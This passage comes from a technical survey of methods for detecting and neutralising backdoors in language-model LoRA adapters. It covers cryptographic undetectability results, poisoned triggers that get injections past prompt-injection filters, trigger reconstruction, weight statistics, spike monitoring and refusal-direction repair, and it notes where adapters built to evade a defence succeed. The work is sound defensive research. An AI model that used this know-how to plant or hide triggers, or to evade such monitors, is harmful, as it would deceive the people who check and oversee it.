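In the second result, the tester has white-box access to all the weights, and also has the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This proof covers a much narrower class of models. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, it applies only to networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution.

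*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish them. The result requires the first layer to be a random matrix that training never changes, the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers to neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also differs from a trigger that brings out a new behaviour, because the trainer's secret is a change that can be added to any input and leaves the output almost the same.

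Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 result that covers some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. This obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and the result requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

### Whether a small adapter escapes

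None of these theorems is about low-rank adapters. The black-box result comes closest, because it applies to a comparison that an adapter's user can make by running the same prompts through the model with and without the adapter. If an adapter could carry out a signature check, no amount of prompting would reveal the check. But a user who has the adapter as a separate file can also inspect its weights, and the black-box proof does not show that the check would stay hidden from that inspection.

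A rank-one adapter is large enough to store a typical cryptographic key, which needs only a few dozen bytes, but computing the check is harder. If the adapter modifies only one layer, the other layers would have to do nearly all of the computation with weights the trainer can't change. That seems hard to arrange, but no proof rules it out for every base model. An adapter spread over all layers at a higher rank offers many more ways to implement the check.

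The adapter's small size doesn't limit ordinary triggers much either. Whether the rank-one adapter has a second trigger depends on whether other text also produces activations that align with its read vector, and that depends on everything the base model computes in earlier layers.

The white-box proofs need a random matrix with a known distribution. An adapter's matrix A is similar, because it usually starts out random and some variants never train it. However, the inputs to A are internal states of the model, not whole numbers that a user can choose, and Wx carries information past the adapter. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to adapters as it stands.

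All these results also assume a trainer who deliberately hides something. They don't imply that honest training produces such backdoors, but they don't show that honestly trained adapters are free of other triggers either, and accidental triggers do occur. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that every network in their class, including the honest ones, has pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. So a claim about all inputs can be false of an honest model even when no efficient algorithm can find a counterexample. It is not known whether anything similar is true of adapters and target behaviours.

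### Relearning a trigger from examples

Most planted triggers enter a model through training examples, without any cryptography in the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that this limits how well such triggers can be hidden. The proof applies when the rule for which inputs count as triggers affects training only through the examples' labels.

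Suppose that training on m labelled examples produces a model that shows the backdoor behaviour on triggers and not on other inputs. Anyone with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and use the resulting model to tell whether a new input is a trigger. Training the backdoor therefore also learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be trained into a model with them either. The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it should cover low-rank adapters as well.

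Kaneko tested this by retraining all the parameters of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model has to multiply each number by its own secret multiplier, add the results and divide by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data; guessing would give 50%.

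| Rule | Backdoored models, new lists | Backdoored models, training lists | Models trained to recover the rule, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 90% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 82% to 87% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones, so the backdoor was also useless to the attacker.

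This helps a tester only if there are labelled examples of the trigger to learn from. In these experiments, half of all possible lists were triggers, so examples were easy to get. Someone who has downloaded an adapter may not have even one. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide representative examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. In another experiment, the trigger was one to ten strings that all had to be present, and an existing search method supplied candidate triggers. With up to two strings, recovering the rule took no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most attempts failed. The search was also given the exact target reply, which someone testing an unfamiliar adapter would not have.

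### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an easier task than finding a trigger. The defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues define success by a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs D and a function f that answers yes or no.
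2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class, which gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can draw more inputs from D, record how the function it received answers them, and use those answers to learn to predict the answer to the input in question. If most of its repeated predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. This works when ε is small, because the samples then rarely include inputs on which f* is corrupted. Random testing is likely to miss those inputs for the same reason, but this defender already has the suspicious input.

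How small ε must be depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, d, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. With unlimited computing power, the best defender fails with a probability roughly proportional to d × ε, so the defence is reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

A small adapter does help here. The rank-one adapter holds 22,528 numbers of 16 bits each, or 360,448 bits in total. Since that many bits are enough to specify any function the adapter can produce, the class of those functions has a VC dimension of at most 360,448. With the constants in the proof sketch, the defender is right at least 90% of the time if the backdoor affects no more than about one input in 54 million. For the whole model of 27 billion weights, the same calculation gives a limit about 1.2 million times stricter.

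This defence is too slow to use on an adapter, because the general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that is easy to learn from examples. They also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit. No one has proved where low-rank adapters on a fixed language model fall between these two cases. In practice, *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors parts of an adapter that are stable on clean inputs and spike when a trigger appears, and reports rejecting 98.49% of malicious inputs on standard tests.

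In the game, the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without this condition, the attacker could choose an original function that already has a backdoor and then remove it, so the defender couldn't tell the original from the altered version. The training data and the model determine a trigger that arises by accident, so it isn't chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the flaw in using their game as an analogy for a model that learns by itself to behave well only in training. They place more hope in defences that examine how a model reaches a particular answer. They prove that such a defence works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, when inputs are uniformly random. The defence flags an input that takes an unusually long path through the tree.

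A user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without recognising it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for some inputs. Instead of asking for x + y, the user asks for x + u and y − u, with a random u, and adds the two answers. A trigger hidden at x and y then rarely takes effect. Their proofs require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function, and there is no such result for free text. Deleting a separate adapter file removes every backdoor in it, but also removes the wanted behaviour.

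### Estimating rates too low to sample

A tester may still want to know how rare a behaviour is when random prompts never produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

P(the output has property C), for inputs drawn from D

Counting the test prompts that produce the behaviour almost always gives zero when the true probability is far below one over the number of prompts, so the count can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Estimating such low probabilities has been studied in a simple case, where the behaviour is a single token that the model ranks first.

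Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws prompts from a different source in which the behaviour is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a class of inputs has a frequency of one in a million in D. If the tester makes it one in ten, then about 1,000 of 10,000 prompts will belong to it. Each firing in this class counts for only 1/100,000, because the tester has made the class 100,000 times as common. If all 1,000 fire, the estimate is

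(1,000 / 10,000) × (1 / 100,000) = one in a million

which is correct, though ordinary sampling would probably have found nothing. The tester must have some way of shifting the source towards the trigger, however. If the new source also hardly ever produces the trigger, the estimate will usually be zero again.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead divides the rare event into steps that are each fairly common. The method gives every prompt a score for how close the model comes to the behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of passing successive levels:

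P(behaviour) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × …

If one prompt in ten passes each level, nine levels reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 prompts per level, that takes 9,000 prompts, where simple sampling would need billions. The method depends on the score rising gradually as prompts get closer to triggering the behaviour. It might work on the code adapters, since codes with one wrong digit sometimes trigger the behaviour and probably raise the score even when they don't. With a backdoor protected by a signature, the score would not rise gradually, because every input without a valid signature gets exactly the original model's answer.

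Even if a model never shows a behaviour in testing, it gives that behaviour some probability on each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities in a sample to predict rare behaviour over a larger number of prompts. Their method can cover broader kinds of behaviour than a single token.

Forecasting from a sample is useful when the riskiest prompts in a large population are more extreme versions of those in the sample, but a separate trigger breaks that pattern. Suppose two adapters behave identically, except that one also has a trigger that appears in one in a billion prompts. On a sample of 10,000 prompts, they will almost certainly give the same probabilities and therefore the same forecast. If the population is large enough to include the trigger, that forecast will be wrong for at least one of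 them.

Even a perfect estimate would only give the rate on D. A tester worried about strange strings could use prompts of 20 random tokens, which could contain any three-token string, but any particular string would appear in only about one prompt in 190 trillion. An exact rate of one in a billion on these prompts would therefore be consistent with almost 190,000 different three-token triggers, each of which worked every time.

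## Searching for unknown triggers from outside and inside the adapter

No test can rule out every trigger, but someone who has downloaded an adapter can look for likely ones. They can try candidate triggers and check the model's output, or examine the adapter's weights and the values it computes as the model processes text. Anyone can confirm a trigger found this way by testing it on fresh prompts with and without the adapter. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no trigger, unless the same search reliably finds triggers in adapters known to have them.

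### A battery of candidate triggers

Lelle's detector for the prompt-injection filters uses a probe battery, a fixed list of candidate triggers. It has 21 opening phrases: the trained phrase, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. Lelle puts each phrase in front of the test injections and records the share that the filter labels BENIGN. Two statistics summarise the 21 shares:

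mean rate = average share over all phrases

gap = highest share − mean rate

The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, which suggests a narrow trigger. The mean rate is high when many phrases work. Both measures are needed, because if every phrase got every injection past the filter, the mean rate would be 100% but the gap would be zero. The table gives the results for six adapters.

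| Mislabelled injections in training | Highest share | Mean rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 21 points |
| 20 | 53% | 9% | 44 points |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 50 | 100% | 32% | 68 points |

The adapter with five mislabelled injections looks clean, which is correct, because its trigger doesn't work.

A real user wouldn't know the trained phrase, so Lelle repeated the analysis without it, and then without any RFC citation. This test used four clean adapters and 30 adapters with 15 to 24 mislabelled injections. Lelle set the cut-off for each statistic at the highest value among the four clean adapters.

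| Battery | Backdoored adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trained phrase | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the trained phrase makes no difference because these filters respond to almost any RFC citation. Without RFC citations, the detector missed only adapters with 15 to 19 mislabelled injections, whose triggers are unreliable. Lelle lists six adapters as missed. The gap missed five and the mean rate missed four, so the list presumably includes every adapter missed by at least one statistic. If so, only three were missed by both, and flagging an adapter when either statistic was too high would have caught 27 of the 30.

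The battery still caught the stronger triggers because they had partly spread to other citations. For example, "As per ISO 27001 Annex A" got 35% to 38% of injections past the two strongest filters. The battery can't detect a trigger that hasn't spread to similar phrases. For this reason, the gap statistic failed entirely on Lelle's other trigger, the "system override" phrase, although Lelle had chosen it to be different in form, not to evade the detector. Lelle reports no test on adapters built to evade the detector.

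A low score therefore supports only the conclusion that no phrase in the battery gets many injections past the filter, and that phrases to which the adapter responds in the same way probably don't either. Lelle says that the detector doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's target output, but both statistics count only one kind of failure, injections labelled BENIGN. Missing an injection is the obvious harm for a filter with two labels, but for an adapter that writes free text, the tester would have to decide beforehand which behaviours to look for.

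### Four clean adapters

The detector has no false alarms in this test because Lelle set each cut-off at the highest clean value. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four and being flagged. The true false-alarm rate could be much lower or much higher than 20%. The 95% upper bound from four adapters is 53% (from (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05).

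Even with a false-positive rate of 20%, most alarms would be false. Suppose one in 100 adapters on a public site has a backdoor and the test battery catches all of them. Out of 1,000 adapters, it would flag ten with a backdoor and 198 without one, so only about 5% of the alarms would be correct.

The cut-off is also very low. With the trained phrase removed, the largest gap among the clean adapters was 2.5 points, about the gap produced when one phrase gets two of the 60 injections past the filter. A third injection would have been enough to flag the adapter. A cut-off of ten points would leave more room for such errors, but it would catch only about 80% of the backdoored adapters.

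Tests on other base models are somewhat reassuring. One clean adapter for a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, had a gap of 1.6 points, and one for Llama had a gap of 1.2, both below the original cut-off. The nine backdoored adapters that Lelle tested on these models had gaps of 17 to 85 points. On Llama, removing the RFC citations didn't weaken the detector, partly because nine of the 25 remaining phrases happened to begin with "per", the opening those filters respond to.

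### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Instead of relying on a fixed list, a tester can have a program search for a string that brings out the behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, does this for each possible label by finding the smallest change that makes the classifier assign it to almost any image. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the change may be a reconstructed trigger. In a language model, the search is for a string t with a high value of

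average over prompts x of ln P(target reply | t and x)

Text can't change gradually in the way that pixels can, so the program has to replace whole tokens. GCG, a widely used search method, starts with an arbitrary string and repeats the following steps:

1. It calculates from the model's gradients which replacements at each position would probably raise the score.
2. It runs the model on a sample of those replacements.
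3. It keeps the best one.

The main difficulty is knowing the target reply. A tester can try both labels of a two-label filter, but may have no idea what an unfamiliar adapter is supposed to write.

The search can also find a string that works without the adapter, such as an instruction to answer incorrectly. To avoid this, the tester can subtract the base model's score:

average over prompts x of [ln P(target reply | t and x, adapter) − ln P(target reply | t and x, base model)]

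A successful search may return any input that triggers the behaviour, not necessarily the string in the training data, so the tester should then find out which other inputs work.

An unsuccessful search shows only that one method, with one target reply and a limited number of steps, found nothing. How much this result tells the tester depends on how often the search succeeds when there is a trigger. The tester can estimate that rate by running the same search on model organisms with similar adapters and known triggers. If the search finds only half of those triggers, failing to find one in the adapter of interest should hardly change the tester's opinion about whether it has one.

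### Reading the trigger from a rank-one adapter

A tester who has the adapter's weights can search for triggers without knowing the target behaviour. The read vector determines what a rank-one adapter responds to, so the tester can look for text that puts the base model in an internal state aligned with that vector.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write such text. The copy receives a vector and is rewarded when its text produces an internal state in the original model that points in a similar direction. It was trained on internal states from ordinary text and directions from another interpretability tool, but not on adapter vectors.

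This takes much less computing time than running a new search for each vector. For internal states taken from web text, GCG used 82 times as much computing time as generating 64 texts with the trained copy, and its matches were worse.

For each adapter, De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated 16 texts from the read vector and counted how many contained the trigger. They did the same with the write vector, counting texts that contained one of the payload words. For comparison, they searched about 10 million short web passages for the 16 whose internal states aligned best with each vector.

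| Target | Generated texts | Web passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, from the read vector | 69% | 49% |
| Three-digit code, from the read vector | 0% | 5% |
| Payload of a word adapter, from the write vector | 85% | 2% |
| Payload of a code adapter, from the write vector | 21% | 2% |

The 69% figure for generated texts is an average over all 32 word adapters, but the 49% figure for web search covers only the first sixteen. On those sixteen, the generated texts named the trigger 61% of the time, so their advantage over web search is 12 percentage points rather than 20. At least one generated text named the trigger for 14 of the sixteen adapters, compared with 12 for the web passages.

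De Schamphelaere and colleagues also used their knowledge of the trigger to choose the sign of each vector. Reversing the signs of both the read and write vectors leaves their product unchanged, so the adapter file doesn't show which direction corresponds to the trigger. They tried both signs and kept the one whose texts named the trigger more often. Choosing the sign by how well its texts revealed the payload lowers the 69% to 43%, and counting the texts from both signs gives 35%.

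The last figure is the most relevant to a user, who would have to read both sets. It is still high enough to be useful, because a word like "Norway" will stand out if a third of the texts mention it. The user can then check the word by putting it in new sentences and comparing the outputs with and without the adapter. However, the rate varies widely between triggers. For "trombone" and "cider", only one of the 16 texts from the better sign contained the trigger, and a user would probably overlook it.

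The rate may also depend heavily on the training sentences. In an earlier run with different sentences, the method recovered the trigger for only five of the first sixteen word adapters, because the read vectors had partly learned the payload instead. Even for the final word adapters, 20% of the texts from the read vectors named the payload.

For the code adapters, 24% of the texts contained a number and many were about sums or equations, but none contained the right code. This is a partial success, because the texts could lead a tester to suspect that the trigger is a number. Nothing in them indicates how many digits it has, but a tester who guesses three can try all 1,000 possibilities.

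Failing to find a trigger in this way is weak evidence that there is none. The adapters for "thicket", "satchel", "lantern" and "sparrow" fired on all their trigger prompts, yet none of the 16 texts named the trigger. The method also missed the triggers of the 16 code adapters, so it failed on 20 of the 48 working adapters. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report no test on adapters built to resist the method.

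The write vector is more informative. The payload appeared in at least one of its texts for 30 of the 32 word adapters, and in all 16 texts for "lantern" and "sparrow". A user could therefore learn what an adapter will write without learning what triggers it. An optimisation search could then use the payload as its target reply, although De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't try this combination.

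### Adapters with more than one direction

Most adapters are harder to read. Lelle's rank-16 filters for Qwen modify 196 matrices, which gives 3,136 read directions. Nor does each row of A have a fixed meaning, because for any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The two sides of the equation have different read and write vectors but change the model in exactly the same way. With rank one, M is a single number, and the only ambiguity that matters is the sign. With higher ranks, a tester can use the singular vectors of BA, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the adapter responds to them. A trigger is not guaranteed to coincide with one of these.

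De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this on one rank-16 adapter with an earlier version of their tool. They trained the adapter on 17 triggered behaviours, of which seven worked reliably. They recovered four of the seven triggers and two of the payloads from the singular vectors. One adapter is not enough to estimate a recovery rate, but the result shows that the approach is not limited to rank one.

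Goel and colleagues, who devised the SEP codes, train a model to describe its own weight changes in words instead of reading directions one at a time. In their experiments with codes, the hidden content is a topic, so an accurate description would reveal the topic but might not reveal the code. The weight changes also share one form of trigger, so a model trained to describe them may fail when the trigger is a topic or a situation. If it reports nothing unusual, that is little evidence against unfamiliar kinds of trigger. Like a word from the read vector, a description is best treated as a lead to test.

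### The size of the weights

Lelle also looked for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. For each modified matrix, take the typical size of the entries in BA:

size = square root of the average squared entry

The statistic is the standard deviation of these sizes across the 196 matrices. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, it perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones among the same 34. Its values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the backdoored ones. If the backdoor had no effect on the statistic, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values about once in 46,000 times.

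The separation between the two groups is real but small. It is about a third of the spread of the clean adapters, based on the reported ranges, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that spread. Testing a few more clean adapters could easily close the gap.

It is also doubtful that the statistic detects a trigger. Adapters trained on three, five and ten mislabelled injections had values of 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean range, although their triggers didn't work. The last value is higher than the average for adapters trained on 20 mislabelled injections (1.085), whose triggers usually worked. The statistic may therefore respond to contradictory labels in the training data. If so, it would also flag an adapter that has no trigger but whose developer accidentally mislabelled a few examples. Training adapters on the same mislabelled injections without the trigger phrase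 would test this.

The method failed on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. It scored a randomly chosen backdoored adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 65% of the time (an AUC of about 0.65), and guessing would give 50%. Eleven of the 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest of the four clean ones. The training seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70, and the best caught nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

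On Llama, the original statistic was about as accurate as guessing, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an irrelevant statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters highest one time in 20, so about one of 19 statistics should do so by luck. Three of the four are also averages of the same matrix sizes over different parts of the adapter, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

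The cut-off for rank 16 doesn't work at other ranks either. It would miss every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. Users can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but to set a new cut-off they would also need several clean adapters of that rank for the same base model, probably trained on similar data with similar settings. Someone who has downloaded a stranger's adapter will rarely have these.

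On the smaller Qwen model, a normal value is some evidence that the adapter was not trained on this kind of mislabelled data, provided it was trained like Lelle's. On the larger model, a normal value is almost no evidence of this. Lelle reports no test of the statistic on adapters built to look normal.

Another of Lelle's experiments suggests that the size of the weights is a poor guide to where the trigger acts. In a backdoored filter, Lelle replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix with those from a clean filter, four layers at a time, and measured how often the trigger still worked on 30 injections. Replacing the down-projections in four of the middle-to-late layers lowered the rate from 73% to 3%. For the gate projections, which grow most in backdoored adapters, the lowest rate was 10%. The experiment covers only one pair of adapters. Because the method requires the trigger, it can only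 help explain a backdoor whose trigger is already known.

### Watching for spikes

*LoRAScan* searches for triggers one prompt at a time. At each modified matrix, it monitors the size of the r numbers that A produces at every token. If M is the largest value in the prompt and m is the average, the spike score is

spike = M × ln(1 + M/m)

The spike score is high when one or a few tokens produce a much stronger response than the rest. Before using the adapter, the operator runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps the 5% of matrices whose spike scores vary least. These prompts also determine the cut-off, and the software rejects any new prompt whose average score over the selected matrices exceeds it.

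The evaluation covers 75 adapters, made from five base models, five kinds of trigger and three behaviours. The method rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and let through 96.59% of an equal number without one. Detection depended heavily on which matrices were monitored. Monitoring a random 5% caught only 55% of triggered prompts, and monitoring every matrix caught 81%.

All 75 adapters had a backdoor, so these results don't show whether the method can distinguish a backdoored adapter from a clean one. A clean adapter may also respond strongly to some unusual prompts, so a rejected prompt doesn't prove that the adapter has a backdoor. If a prompt passes, the odds that it contains a trigger fall by a factor of about 64, assuming the adapter resembles those in the evaluation. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the prompt doesn't contain a trigger, but it doesn't show that the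 adapter has none.

The cut-off should reject about one clean prompt in 1,000 if the scores follow a normal distribution, but the observed rate was 34 in 1,000. Forty prompts are too few to show how often extreme scores occur. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger in ordinary use, only about one in 350 rejected prompts would contain one, and the rest would be false alarms.

A tester could still search the rejected prompts for the trigger. *LoRAScan* proposes, as future work, cleaning a suspicious input by masking its tokens in turn and measuring how far the spike score falls. The same procedure might identify the trigger, and running the prompt with and without the suspected tokens would confirm it.

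The benchmark may be easier than real use. ONION, an older method that looks only at the text and removes words that make it less natural, caught 72% of the same triggered prompts, so many of the triggers must look out of place. An everyday word such as "Norway" in a sentence about travel would be a harder test for ONION, and it isn't clear how *LoRAScan* would do. *LoRAScan* acknowledges that attackers could design adapters to evade this defence, but doesn't test any.

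### Changes in the refusal direction

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, look for a side effect of one kind of backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. At each layer, they calculate a refusal direction:

refusal direction = average internal state on harmful prompts − average internal state on harmless prompts

They then take the cosine between the base model's direction and the adapted model's. A value near 1 means the adapter barely changes the direction. None of the prompts needs to contain the trigger.

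In a comparison of one clean adapter with five backdoored ones on Llama-3.1-8B, the clean adapter's refusal direction was consistently the most stable. The clean adapter would rank first by chance one time in six, so this result is only suggestive. The comparison also doesn't show how much a clean adapter can change the direction if, for example, it is trained to answer medical questions that the base model refuses.

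High stability suggests, at most, that the adapter hasn't learned to comply with harmful requests in a similar way. There is no obvious reason why training an adapter to write about a fairy tale after a code would change the refusal direction.

Huo and colleagues use the direction mainly to repair adapters. During each reply, their software adds the base model's refusal direction, along with a smaller correction for the adapter, to the internal state in the last eight layers. The operator doesn't have to decide whether the adapter has a backdoor. For adapters trained on mathematics problems, the average firing rate fell from 77% to 39% on Llama-3-8B, from 74% to 40% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78% to 50% on Mistral-7B. On clean adapters, the repair changed mathematics accuracy by less than two points.

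The repair therefore takes little effort but is incomplete, so someone who knows the trigger could keep trying until it fires. Sometimes the repair has little effect. For Mistral adapters trained on commonsense questions, the average firing rate fell only from 79% to 71%.

Huo and colleagues also tested the repair on five adapters trained with the defence in mind. Before the repair, these fired on an average of 79% of prompts, the same as comparable adapters trained without it in mind. After the repair, the ordinary adapters fired on 35% and the defence-aware ones on 62%. The experiment didn't test how well the refusal direction distinguishes clean adapters from backdoored ones. But high stability is probably also less reassuring when the adapter's maker knows somebody will check it.
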